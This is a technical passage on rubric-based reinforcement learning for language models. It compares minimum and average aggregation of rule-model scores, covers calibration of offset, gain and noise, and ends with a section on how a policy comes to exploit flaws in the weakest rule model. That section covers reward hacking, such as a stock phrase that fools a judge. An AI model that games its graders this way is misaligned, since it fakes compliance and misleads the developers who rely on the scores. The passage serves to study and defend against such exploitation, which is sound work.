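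Training pressure also spreads within a response, because every token receives the same advantage, whichever aggregation produced the reward (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, *Focal Reward*, 2026). Under the minimum, GRPO therefore discourages A's clear explanation along with its poor urgent-care advice. *Enhancing Rubric-based RL via Self-Distillation* (2026) tries to prevent this. Its method finds tokens that helped satisfy a criterion in responses with negative advantages, and makes those tokens' advantages positive. It beat ordinary rubric training on medical and science benchmarks with about half as many optimization steps, which suggests that penalizing whole responses does suppress useful text.

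### Comparing scores from different rules

The binding rule is urgent care for A, B and D, but plain language for C. The minimum ranks B above C because B's 0.5 for urgent care is higher than C's 0.4 for plain language, even though C scores 0.8 for urgent care. If a developer chose the minimum to protect urgent care, it would still rank the response with weaker urgent-care advice higher, because the other response contains jargon.

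This ranking makes sense only if 0.5 from one rule model means about the same level of compliance as 0.5 from another. If the plain-language model gave every response 0.15 more, C's minimum would rise to 0.55 and C would become the best response in the group. Under the average, the same shift wouldn't change any advantage, because it would raise all four rewards equally and GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. A rule model that scores every response too high or too low by the same amount can therefore change the ranking under the minimum but not under the average.

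### Each response's minimum, or the minimum of the averages

So far the minimum has applied to each response separately. An alternative is to average each rule's scores over many responses first, then take the lowest average. Suppose a policy writes two responses equally often, and they score (1, 0) and (0, 1) on two rules. Each response has a minimum of 0, so the average of the minimums is 0. But each rule's average score is 0.5, so the minimum of the averages is 0.5.

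In the health assistant, this policy would give half its users a good explanation without telling them to go to hospital, and would send the other half to hospital without answering their question. Every response fails, but the minimum of the averages is still half the maximum score. If a requirement must hold in every response, the developer needs the per-response minimum. Williams puts it inside the expectation by combining each response's scores before PPO maximizes the average result, but Yuan and colleagues' adaptive weights respond to averages over many responses.

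In *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024) use the minimum of the averages. They study controllers with several objectives rather than language models. They look for the policy π that maximizes the lowest *J*ₖ(π), where *J*ₖ(π) is the expected total reward of π on objective *k*.

The best policy for this goal may have to choose at random between actions. Their example has three actions, with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) on two objectives. Always taking the first or second action gives a minimum of 0, and always taking the third gives 1. Choosing between the first two with equal probability gives an average of 1.5 on both objectives, so this mixture is best. A per-response minimum would assign the actions rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and the policy would learn to take the third every time.

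The right answer depends on the task. Park and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated traffic light, with one objective for each direction of traffic. The light can serve north–south traffic for a while and then switch to east–west, because the four directions don't all need to be green at once. But the user with chest pain needs a single response that satisfies both rules.

An algorithm can't compute the minimum of the averages from one response at a time, because which objective has the lowest average depends on all of the policy's responses. Park and colleagues instead search for weights on the objectives. For any fixed weights, ordinary reinforcement learning finds the policy with the highest weighted sum. They look for the weights that make this highest sum as small as possible, and prove that the resulting value equals the highest achievable minimum.

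In the three-action example, these weights are one half each, so the first two actions earn 1.5 and the third earns 1. The weights still don't determine the policy, because always taking the first action also earns the best weighted sum, even though its minimum rule score is 0. The researchers therefore add a bonus for randomness, which makes the policy choose the first two actions equally often. As the bonus shrinks toward zero, the probability of each of these two actions approaches one half.

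The method was compared with two alternatives, one trained on the average reward and the other on the expected minimum of each episode. The first test was a maze with one item of one type and three of another, grouped near different exits. The traffic results give the total reward for the worst direction, and values closer to zero mean less waiting.

| Training objective | Maze: first type (of 1) | Maze: second type (of 3) | Traffic light: worst direction |
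|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.76 | 2.56 | −2397 |
| Expected minimum per episode | 0.64 | 0.60 | −1837 |
| Minimum of the averages | 0.96 | 2.88 | −1455 |

In the maze, the per-episode minimum did worst on both types of item. Park and colleagues explain that the minimum stayed at zero until the agent had found both types, which rarely happened early on, so learning was slow. In the traffic simulation, where every direction had a waiting time from the start, the per-episode minimum beat the average. The evaluation measures the minimum of the averages, which favors the method that optimizes it. This advantage doesn't explain the maze result, because an agent that collects every item does best on either measure.

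Huang and colleagues describe the Min-Score baseline, for which they cite Park and colleagues, as "bottleneck-style weights with minimum criterion score". They trained three Qwen models on rubric criteria, using eight responses per prompt. On average across six benchmarks, Min-Score improved on the untrained models, but equal weights did better by 2.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 4.1 for Qwen3-8B and 4.2 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. On HealthBench, the gap was about a point or less. On Arena-Hard, a test of general responses, the smallest model scored 37.2 with Min-Score, compared with 39.9 untrained and 48.1 with equal weights. These benchmarks show that using the minimum gave lower overall quality than equal weights, but they don't measure whether the weakest criterion in each response improved.

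### When the binding rule changes

Raising response A's urgent-care score increases its minimum only until that score reaches 0.8, where it ties with plain language for the lowest. In a group, a change in which rule is lowest can reverse the ranking. Suppose training raises every response's urgent-care score by 0.4, up to a maximum of 1, and leaves the other scores alone. The minimums become 0.7 for A, 0.6 for B, 0.4 for C and 0.6 for D. A's advantage goes from −0.45 to +1.15, and C's goes from +0.45 to −1.61. C hasn't become worse on any rule, but its jargon is now the most serious weakness in the group. Using the minimum has shifted the training pressure to plain language without the developer having to schedule weights.

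The pressure can also move back. If the policy simplifies its language by leaving out warnings, urgent care becomes the binding rule again, and training may alternate between the two. Noise in the rule models makes this more likely when the scores are close. Suppose a response deserves 0.6 on two rules, and each model independently errs by 0.1, upward or downward with equal probability. The minimum is then 0.5 three times out of four, and chance can determine which rule sets it.

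### When the binding rule can't be improved

A rule that no response satisfies affects a sum and a minimum differently. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that under a weighted sum, a criterion that every response passes or every response fails adds the same amount to each reward. GRPO subtracts this amount, so the policy keeps learning from the other criteria.

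Under the minimum, by contrast, GRPO reinforces nothing when every response in the group has the same score on the binding rule. If all four responses in the example scored 0.1 for urgent care, only the average would still reinforce A, which answers the question well in plain language.

Graded scores are rarely identical, and small differences can be worse than a tie. Suppose the urgent-care scores are 0.10, 0.11, 0.10 and 0.09, and differ only because of noise in the rule model. GRPO divides by the tiny standard deviation and produces advantages of 0, +1.41, 0 and −1.41, which are as large as those from the real differences in the table. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the same bias for questions that the policy gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong. GRPO usually adds a small constant to the standard deviation, but this prevents the problem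 only if the constant is large compared with the noise. A developer can instead set the advantages to zero whenever the spread of the group's scores is no larger than the rule model's error.

The remedy for a stuck rule depends on why it is stuck. If the policy has never learned the behavior, it needs examples. *CompoWorld* first trains its policy to imitate verified successful attempts, which makes it more likely that a later group contains a success to reinforce. If the rule can't be satisfied on a particular prompt, the minimum should exclude it for that prompt. If the rule model returns a low score for everything, it needs repair. Until the cause is fixed, moving the rule to the average at least lets the policy learn from the other rules.

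### Sending pressure where the responses differ

POW3R, a method from Tyagi and colleagues, instead gives more weight to criteria that some of the current responses pass and others fail, because those are the ones the policy can learn from at the moment.

They first measured how much of a fixed set of weights goes to criteria that give no training signal. Two untrained models answered 1,300 prompts, drawn from HealthBench and from a collection of questions about images, and a judge gave a yes-or-no verdict on every criterion. The judge passed every response on 17% to 26% of the criteria and failed every response on another 20% to 33%. Together these criteria held 45% to 51% of the weight, and the importance people had assigned to a criterion was almost unrelated to whether it separated the responses.

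The loss is smaller than those percentages suggest, because dividing by the group's spread restores the overall size of the signal. The fixed weights do distort the balance between criteria. Tyagi and colleagues sort criteria into categories, such as truthfulness and style, and give each category an equal share of the reward. A category made up mostly of stuck criteria has less influence on training than its share implies.

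For each criterion, POW3R takes the pass rate *p* and computes a contrast *g* = √(*p*(1 − *p*) + 0.0001), which is highest when half the responses pass. It compares this with the weighted average contrast *ḡ* in the same category and calculates

factor = 0.5 + 0.5 × *g*/*ḡ*, limited to the range from 0.67 to 1.5

The factor multiplies the weight that people gave the criterion, and POW3R rescales the results so that each category keeps its share. For three equally weighted criteria with pass rates of 0, 0.5 and 1, the factors are 0.67, 1.5 and 0.67, so the second criterion's share of the weight rises from 33% to 53%. POW3R closes a fifth of the remaining gap to these factors after each pass through the data. The criteria with pass rates of 0 and 1 keep some weight, so they can influence the reward as soon as responses begin to differ on them.

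The minimum over the same three criteria would be 0 for every response, because all the responses fail the first criterion. POW3R would still reward those that pass the second. It also uses one set of weights for the whole group, whereas the minimum may come from a different rule for each response. POW3R's weakness is that its reward is still a sum, so a response can compensate for failing a hard requirement by passing others, and a factor of at most 1.5 won't prevent this.

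The experiments also included an all-or-nothing reward, labeled "binary" below. On the image questions, this reward depended only on the required criteria. Each model wrote 16 responses per prompt, and a stronger judge from the same family as the training judge scored the final models. The table shows the percentage of image questions on which a response met every required criterion, averaged over three runs for the trained models.

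| Reward | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 14.7 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| Binary | 14.6 | 18.3 | 7.6 |
| Fixed weighted sum | 17.9 | 20.7 | 8.5 |
| Fixed weights, balanced by category | 18.7 | 21.6 | 9.4 |
| POW3R | 20.2 | 22.6 | 10.3 |

Training with the binary reward, which is given only for meeting every requirement, did not make full success more common, whereas training with each of the three partial-credit rewards did. This is good evidence against a minimum over yes-or-no verdicts when full success is rare, but weaker evidence against a graded minimum, which produces fewer ties.

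POW3R's own advantage over the category-balanced weights was smaller, at 0.9 to 1.5 points on this measure, and on the medical questions it was best on full success for only one of three models. It also trained faster on the image questions, where Qwen3-VL-4B reached a validation score of 46 by step 83, compared with step 249 for the fixed sum. The reported checkpoints are 83 steps apart, so this timing is approximate. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), a later paper by other researchers, reports that its new method beat ordinary GRPO by 1.7 points and POW3R by 0.8, which puts POW3R about 0.9 points above ordinary GRPO.

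## Putting rule scores on a common scale

Because the minimum compares scores from different rule models, a score of 0.5 has to mean about the same level of compliance for every rule. An average doesn't need this, since a constant error in one model shifts every response's reward equally.

Fan and colleagues write a rule score as a sum of three parts, which also helps to separate the defects that can spoil this comparison:

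score = *a* + Δ*Y* + ε

Here *Y* is 1 if the response complies with the rule and 0 if it doesn't, and *a* is the rule model's average score for violating responses. An *offset* is a constant error that raises or lowers all of a rule model's scores, and it is included in *a*. The *gain*, Δ, is the difference between the model's average scores for compliant and violating responses. The *noise*, ε, is the remainder, which varies from response to response.

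### Offset

Suppose the health assistant has only two rules, and the plain-language model scores every response 0.4 too low.

| Response | Urgent care | Plain language, correct | Plain language, with offset | Average, correct | Average, with offset | Minimum, correct | Minimum, with offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
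| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The offset lowers every average by 0.2, so the order and GRPO's advantages stay the same. Under the minimum, the offset makes plain language the lowest-scoring rule on all three responses, so urgent care stops affecting the reward. A then ranks first because it has the plainest language, even though it gives the worst urgent-care advice and would rank last without the offset.

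Only the difference between the two models' offsets affects the ranking. If the plain-language model were correct and the urgent-care model scored every response 0.4 too high, the minimums would be 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, and A would again come first. A model that scores a critical rule too high can therefore remove the protection the developer wanted from using the minimum.

Scoring a response several times doesn't remove an offset. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audited language models as essay graders and found that each judge erred consistently in its own direction. Repeated scoring therefore only made a biased estimate more precise. The best judge's error was smaller than the disagreement between two trained human raters on only one of four sets of essays. Subtracting each judge's average severity reduced the error but didn't eliminate it.

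Preference models have a more basic problem because they usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding any constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the training data can't determine the constant, which may differ from prompt to prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that this makes the minimum over an ensemble of such models meaningless, and the same argument applies to a minimum over rules. They address the problem with a small training penalty on the square of the summed scores for each pair of responses, which pulls the scores toward zero.

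The penalty works for an ensemble because every member learns from the same pairs. For different rules, a score of zero would mean a typical training response, which might comply with one rule and break another. Models that learn from labels on individual responses, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", don't have an undetermined constant.

Another way to remove the constant is to subtract the score of a *reference response* to the same prompt. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) does this, then converts the difference into the probability *p* that people would prefer the response to the reference. The reward is the sum of log *p* over the rules. If the judgments on different rules are independent, this sum is the log probability that the response beats the reference for every rule.

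If one response has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 on two rules and another has 0.45 and 0.99, their raw Bradley-Terry scores have the same sum. Under the transformed reward, the first response has a probability of 0.81 of beating both references, and the second has about 0.45. The transformation also flattens high scores. When the policy is optimized on raw scores with a KL penalty of weight 1, raising a probability from 0.99 to 0.999 makes a response about ten times as likely, relative to the alternative. With the transformed scores, the factor is only 1.01.

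Wang and colleagues trained a small version of PaLM 2 to be helpful and harmless. The transformed rewards improved it more than the raw sum did at every strength of KL penalty they tried. For harmlessness, the references were variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, the reference was the 85th percentile score, estimated from 64 responses the model gave before reinforcement learning. A percentile is a risky reference for a hard requirement, because if the policy breaks the rule in nearly all its responses, the response at the 85th percentile breaks it too. A response that people have checked for compliance is a safer reference.

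### Gain

Suppose the urgent-care model gives violating responses 0.1 and compliant ones 0.9, while the plain-language model gives them 0.5 and 0.7. A response that satisfies both rules has a minimum score of 0.7. Breaking the urgent-care rule lowers that minimum by 0.6, but breaking the plain-language rule lowers it by only 0.2.

The minimum can also miss a violation completely. If a third rule model gives compliant responses only 0.5, the minimum is already 0.5, and breaking the plain-language rule doesn't change it. The minimum registers every violation only if each rule's score for violating responses is lower than every other rule's score for compliant ones.

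The obvious repair is to subtract *a* from each score and divide by Δ, so that violating responses average 0 and compliant ones average 1 on every rule. Fan and colleagues tested this for an average of the scores, using the true labels to calculate *a* and Δ. To explain the result, they split the difference between two responses' rewards into three terms:

- the *base signal*, which is what the difference would be if every criterion had the average gain
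- the *imbalance*, which adds or subtracts for criteria whose gains are above or below that average
- the *residual*, which comes from the noise

The constants *a* cancel in the subtraction, but the imbalance can raise or lower accuracy. With Mistral-7B as the judge, raw scores ordered 99.00% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favored the better response and 86.44% when it favored the worse one.

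Equalizing the gains removes the imbalance, but it made the rankings worse. The table gives the percentage of response groups that each method ranked entirely correctly. In the RubricHub-6 dataset, the true labels come from a model's review rather than from people.

| Judge and dataset | Raw scores | Equalized gains | Clipped scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.30 | 70.26 | 77.22 |
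| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.87 | 12.39 | 16.11 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.89 | 79.14 | 85.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 36.99 | 21.95 | 42.12 |

Fan and colleagues explain that dividing by a small gain enlarges the noise. If two rule models both have noise of 0.1 and have gains of 0.8 and 0.2, the noise after division is 0.125 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

The test may exaggerate the damage from equalizing gains, because the researchers estimated gains separately for each group of responses and left a criterion's scores unchanged if every response in the group met it or every one failed it. Mistral-7B's raw gains averaged about 22 on PointRubric, so an unchanged criterion kept its noise on that scale while the others now had a gain of 1. Equalizing usually did less damage when the researchers first converted the scores to probabilities, which already lie between 0 and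 1. On RubricHub-6 with Qwen3.6-27B, the loss was 5.49 points instead of 15.04.

Their own remedy, Dual-Center Clipping, limits extreme scores instead of equalizing the gains. For each prompt, it pools the scores of all responses on all criteria and splits them into a low and a high cluster, choosing the split that leaves scores closest to their cluster's median. It then raises any score below the low cluster's median to that median, lowers any score above the high cluster's median to that median, and averages the results.

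Clipping gave the best rankings in all four settings, though in one it beat raw scores by only half a point. Most of the benefit for ranking came from the upper limit. Clipping from above alone ranked 1,004 of 1,964 groups correctly, compared with 1,007 for clipping at both ends. Clipping also helped when Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing prompts, three times for each method. The model's score on WritingBench, a test of writing quality, rose from 43.3 before training to 45.8 with raw scores and 52.2 with clipped ones.

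All these experiments averaged the criteria rather than taking a minimum. The warning about small gains should still apply, probably with more force, because stretching a noisy rule's scores makes that rule more likely to be the lowest. The upper limit is useful under an average because it stops one very high score from outweighing several others, which can't happen under a minimum. The lower limit may matter more for a minimum. In one PointRubric group, a response that met three criteria ranked below a response that met one, because the judge scored the first much lower on a criterion that both had failed. Under a minimum, an extreme score like this can set the whole reward.

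Dual-Center Clipping also doesn't provide a pass mark. It applies the same limits to every criterion, so offsets between criteria remain. If every response in a group breaks the rules, the upper limit separates severe violations from milder ones, rather than violations from compliance.

### Normalizing scores without labels

A developer can also rescale each rule's scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, which needs no labels. *GDPO* (2026) does this for each reward within a group of responses, then adds up the rescaled rewards. These rescaled values are relative to the group, which is a problem if the developer takes their minimum instead of their sum.

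Suppose four responses all use plain language and score 0.95, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.95 on that rule. On the urgent-care rule, three of them comply and score 0.9, while one violates it and scores 0.1. After normalization, the lowest plain-language score is −1.41 and the lowest urgent-care score is −1.73. A response that was only 0.01 below the plain-language average now scores almost as low on that rule as a response that fails to send someone to hospital scores on urgent care.

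*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) keeps the scale fixed during training. Before GRPO starts, the policy answers a large set of validation prompts, and the method records the mean and standard deviation of each reward. It normalizes with these values throughout training, because recomputed statistics would fluctuate as the policy changes. The fixed scale also avoids magnifying tiny differences within a group. But a score of zero then corresponds to the starting policy's typical performance, which is useless as a pass mark if that policy usually fails to mention urgent care.

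### Noise

Noise biases the minimum downward because the lowest of several scores is more likely to be one with a negative error. Suppose a response satisfies *k* rules equally well, and the errors in its scores are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The figures below are calculated, not measured.

| Number of rules | Expected minimum, in standard deviations below the true score | Bias if the error is 0.05 |
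|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.058 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.077 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.093 |

The bias depends on how many rules score close to the lowest, so it differs between responses and GRPO doesn't fully remove it by subtracting the group's mean. With an error of 0.05, a response whose ten true scores are all 0.80 has an expected minimum of about 0.72. A response with nine true scores of 0.95 and one of 0.75 has an expected minimum of about 0.75, because the nine high scores almost never fall below the low one. On average, the second response gets the higher reward even though its lowest true score is lower. The bias would be smaller if errors moved all of a response's scores up or down together, as one judge's errors might.

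Unequal noise also changes which rule binds. If ten rules are equally satisfied, but nine have an error of 0.05 and one has an error of 0.2, then by calculation the noisy rule binds on about 36% of responses, compared with 10% if all ten had the same error. The reward is also noisier under the minimum, with a standard deviation of about 0.09, compared with 0.025 under the average. A soft minimum reduces this effect if its temperature suits the noise.

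Averaging repeated scores reduces noise but not offset, and it takes 16 independent scores to reduce a random error of 0.2 to 0.05. Repeating the same judge prompt may also miss part of the noise. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) notes that agreement between repeated samples measures only the randomness in how the judge generates text. A developer has to vary the wording of the instructions to find out how much the scores depend on it.

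Noise probably differs between rules in practice. In *Autorubric* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash gave yes-or-no verdicts on reports from three research agents. The two judges agreed on 74% of verdicts about optional criteria and 81% of those about core criteria.

### Giving less weight to unreliable rules

In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) reduce the influence of rules that seem unreliable. They had Llama3-70B score responses from about 70,000 preference pairs on ten safety rules, using a scale from 0 to 1. For each rule, they calculated the *entropy* of the scores, which is zero if every response gets the same score and highest if the scores are spread evenly over the possible values. They also measured how often the rule gave the higher score to the response that people preferred. Rules with higher entropy tended to match people's preferences less often, with a correlation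 of −0.84 on one dataset, −0.96 on another and −0.93 on the two combined.

ENCORE then takes a weighted average of the rule scores. At the default setting, a rule with entropy *H* gets a weight proportional to exp(−*H*/2), so a rule whose entropy is 1 higher than another's gets 39% less weight. RewardBench tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses. On its safety tasks, ENCORE's accuracy was 88.5%, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for weights from a small trained network. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With a different starting model, ENCORE scored 83.1% and equal weights 77.7%. These experiments tested reward models and didn't train any policies.

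When a response satisfies all its rules about equally, the minimum is most often the noisiest rule's score, whereas ENCORE would usually give that rule less weight.

However, a rule can have high entropy without being noisy, because ENCORE calculates entropy over ratings of many different responses, some of which may comply with the rule while others don't. An accurate rule model that gives half the responses 0 and the other half 1 has the highest entropy possible with two scores. The ENCORE paper proves that high-entropy rules receive negligible weight when the weights are learned from preferences, but the proof assumes that such a rule doesn't score better responses higher, which is the point in dispute. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* describes DIVA, which gives *more* weight to criteria whose scores vary across responses.

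A broken rule model that gives every response 0.9 would have the lowest entropy and so get the highest weight. *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes constant ratings as unlikely from a capable judge and suggests that they could mean every response does comply. It also repeats the analysis with a smaller rating model and finds correlations of −0.94 for ten rules and −0.89 for twenty. The pattern therefore looks fairly robust for safety rules of this kind, but it can't replace checking each rule model against labels.

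To reduce a noisy rule's influence on the minimum, a developer has to shrink the rule's shortfall, which is how far its score falls below the pass mark. If the pass mark is 1, halving the shortfall of a score of 0.6 raises the score to 0.8. Multiplying the score itself by a small weight would make the least trusted rule set the minimum more often, because it lowers the score. For example, halving a score of 0.8 gives 0.4.

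### A calibration procedure

These steps give the pass mark the same meaning for every rule. They draw on the methods above, but no experiment has tested the whole sequence.

1. **Label responses for each rule.** People should mark about 100 compliant and 100 violating responses per rule, mostly from the policy's own output and including near misses. If violations are rare, edit good responses to create them. With 100 violations, an estimated false-accept rate of 5% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Use many different prompts, because the rule model may make the same mistake on several responses to one prompt.

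2. **Measure each rule model's errors.** Record its average score for compliant and for violating responses, the spread around each average, and how often it accepts violations or rejects compliant responses. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* recommends reporting these error rates for each line of a checklist, because they show which lines to rewrite. A single reliability figure for the whole rubric doesn't. The labels also separate a strict rule model from a difficult rule. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* estimates a criterion's difficulty and how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones, using only the judge's verdicts. These quantities resemble offset and gain, but a criterion can look difficult either because the policy often fails it or because the judge is too strict.

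3. **Choose a pass mark with a shared meaning.** One option is the score that only 5% of labeled violations exceed. Suppose this is 0.6 for urgent care and 0.4 for plain language. Then check how many compliant responses fall below the mark. If there are many, the rule or its model needs work before the rule goes under a minimum.

4. **Rescale and clip.** Let *s* be the rule score, *v* the average score of labeled violations and *m* the pass mark. The calibrated score is (*s* − *v*) / (*m* − *v*), with a maximum of 1. Suppose *v* is 0.3 for urgent care and 0.1 for plain language. A response that scores 0.5 for urgent care and 0.4 for plain language gets calibrated scores of 0.67 and 1, so urgent care is now the binding rule. Without calibration it would have been plain language. A minimum score of 0 prevents one extreme score from dominating the group, although clear violations then tie.

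5. **Check the noise again after rescaling.** An error of 0.05 becomes 0.17 if the gap between *v* and *m* is 0.3, but 0.5 if the gap is 0.1. If the gap is that small, improve the rule model instead of stretching its scores, and keep the rule in the average until then.

6. **Recheck as training proceeds.** Keep the calibration fixed between checks so that the reward doesn't shift from one step to the next. At each check, score the original labeled responses again. If their scores have moved, the rule model has changed, perhaps because its provider released a new version. Then label a new sample from the current policy, which may have started to write responses that the old sample didn't cover.

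Clipping at the pass mark removes much of the noise among good responses. Suppose all ten rules in the earlier example have true scores 0.2 above their pass marks, before any rescaling. The nine accurate models almost never return a score below the mark, so they now have almost no effect on the ranking. The noisy model still scores about 16% of responses below the mark, by calculation, so clipping can't replace a better rule model. Responses that pass every rule now tie, and the average of the tradeable qualities has to rank them. The policy also gains nothing from pushing a score further past the mark, whether by complying better or by fooling the rule model.

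Rechecks may matter more as the policy improves. In *Autorubric*, the two judges agreed on 83.5% of core criteria for the weakest research agent but only 77.2% for the strongest. After correction for chance, the drop was larger, from 0.64 to 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Part of that larger drop may be an artifact, because chance agreement is high when most verdicts are passes. Still, a rule model that did well on an early policy's obvious failures may do worse on a later policy's subtler ones. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* updates its estimates at every training step. Compared with frozen estimates, this raised the correlation between predicted and actual pass rates on the next step by only 1.7 points out of 100, so occasional rechecks may be enough.

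## Judging whether the weakest rule model will be exploited

Calibration makes rule scores comparable on the kinds of responses that people have labeled. During training, the policy starts to write other kinds, and some of these may score high on a rule model without complying with its rule. The policy's gain from such responses depends on the aggregation, and a developer can estimate that gain before training.

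### What fooling a rule model pays

Suppose a typical response has true scores of 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.75 and 0.4 on five rules, and the rule models score it correctly. But the last rule's model has a flaw that makes it return 0.95 for any response containing a certain stock phrase. If the policy really tries to comply with that rule, it can raise its score to 0.5. The table shows how much this change and some others add to the reward.

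| Change to the response | Gain under the average | Gain under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Fool the last rule's model (0.4 to 0.95) | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Comply better with the last rule (0.4 to 0.5) | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Fool the fourth rule's model (0.75 to 0.95) | 0.04 | 0 |
| Comply better with the first four rules (all to 0.95) | 0.10 | 0 |

Fooling the last model raises the combined score about three times as much under the minimum as under the average, but fooling the fourth model doesn't raise the minimum at all. Which model has the flaw therefore matters as much as how large the flaw is.

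The gain under the minimum stops at 0.35 because the fourth rule's score becomes the lowest once the last score passes 0.75. If *a* is the lowest score, *b* the next-lowest and *f* the score that fooling produces, the gain is min(*f*, *b*) − *a*. Under an average over *k* rules, the gain is (*f* − *a*)/*k*, which *b* does not limit. The minimum is therefore most dangerous when one rule scores far below all the others. If the fourth rule had scored 0.45 instead of 0.75, fooling the last model would have raised the minimum by only 0.05, less than half the gain under the average.

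### Why relative payoffs matter more

GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards in a group, so the size of these gains doesn't directly affect the policy update. If one response out of eight scores higher than seven tied responses, its advantage is √7, or about 2.65, whether the margin is 0.35 or 0.11. Fooling the rule model raises the reward about three times as much under the minimum, but in such a group GRPO reinforces it equally under both aggregations.

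The aggregations differ when the group also contains other improvements. For example, a group might contain five typical responses, one that fools the last model, one that complies better with the last rule, and one that complies better with the first four rules.

| Response | Advantage under the average | Advantage under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the last rule's model | +1.82 | +2.54 |
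| Complies better with the first four rules | +1.60 | −0.49 |
| Complies better with the last rule | −0.20 | +0.38 |
| Typical (each of five) | −0.65 | −0.49 |

Under the average, GRPO reinforces real work on the first four rules almost as strongly as the trick. Under the minimum, it discourages that work, so the trick has less competition. The minimum is better than the average for real work on the last rule, because fooling that rule's model is rewarded 3.5 times as much as complying better with the rule, compared with 5.5 times under the average.

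Dividing by the spread also makes it hard to neutralize a flawed rule by giving it a small weight in a sum. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained policies on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and a deliberately flawed reward for any negative answer. Qwen3-1.7B ended up giving negative answers almost every time at every weight they tried for the flawed reward, from 0.1 to 0.5. They explain that when no response in a group is correct, only the flawed reward distinguishes the responses, and dividing by the spread restores it to full strength. With the larger Qwen3-4B, a weight of 0.1 did not cause this collapse. Moving a foolable rule out of the minimum and into an average therefore does not guarantee that the policy will stop exploiting it.

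### When real improvement runs out

Fooling a model is only worth more than complying if compliance can't reach the next-lowest score. Let *h* be the highest score the policy can reach by complying. The extra payoff from fooling is then

min(*f*, *b*) − min(*h*, *b*)

In the example this is 0.75 − 0.5, or 0.25. If complying could raise the last rule's score to 0.8, fooling and complying would both raise the minimum by 0.35, so the minimum would not favor fooling. Fooling would still raise the average by 0.03 more than complying. Clipping scores at a pass mark has a similar effect, because a response that reaches the mark by complying already has the highest score available.

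The opposite happens when a rule is hard to satisfy. After the policy has raised the last score from 0.4 to 0.5, that rule still sets the reward. Doing better on the other four rules still doesn't increase the reward, and the policy can gain the remaining 0.25 only by exploiting the flaw. Training therefore keeps pushing the policy to exploit the rule model after the policy has run out of ways to comply.

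The policy also has many chances to find the flaw. If one response in a thousand contains the stock phrase, a run with 64 prompts per step and eight responses to each will produce one about every two steps. Rarity delays exploitation but may not prevent it. Li and colleagues calculated how a simplified policy changes when scores are summed and an easier behavior receives a slightly higher reward than one that pursues the main task. The main-task behavior started with a probability of 45% and the easier one with 5%. GRPO first made the main-task behavior more common, then replaced it with the easier one.

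One proof shows that the easier behavior wins from any starting point under a class of aggregations that treat both rewards alike. The proof requires a positive reward for satisfying only one of the two, so it doesn't cover the minimum. In the same model, the minimum gives both behaviors the same expected reward, and the theory doesn't predict which one wins.

### How easily the model can be fooled

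One way to judge a rule model's weakness is to measure its accuracy on a test set. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) ranks reward models for image generation by how well they predict people's preferences, and hypothesizes that the less accurate ones are easier to exploit. This is plausible, but a model that is accurate on ordinary responses can still do badly on the unusual responses that training produces.

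Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured this drop. They learned which next tokens were plausible in the reward model's training data, and called a response *unsupported* if it contained any other token. They then compared responses written during training with the original model's responses to the same prompts, using a stronger model's preferences as the ground truth. The reward model agreed with the stronger model on 75.91% of the pairs with supported responses, about the same as on its test set. For unsupported responses, agreement fell to 58.10%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The share of unsupported responses grew as training went on.

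A developer can look for flaws directly by optimizing against each rule model alone. The method that takes the least work is *best-of-n* sampling, in which the developer samples many responses to a prompt, keeps the one the rule model scores highest, and has people check whether it complies. The highest score among violating responses estimates *f*, and the highest among compliant ones estimates *h*. These estimates may be too low because the search only finds tricks that the untrained policy already produces occasionally.

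A short training run searches further. Li and colleagues trained a separate policy on each reward for 300 steps and measured how far it moved from the original model, using the KL divergence per token estimated on text the trained policy wrote. Policies trained on the flawed or easy rewards moved 2.8 to 23 times as far as those trained on correctness. The choice of text matters because the original model's text almost never contains the trick the policy has learned. On that text, the brevity policy looked closer to the original than the correctness policy did in one of the mathematics tests.

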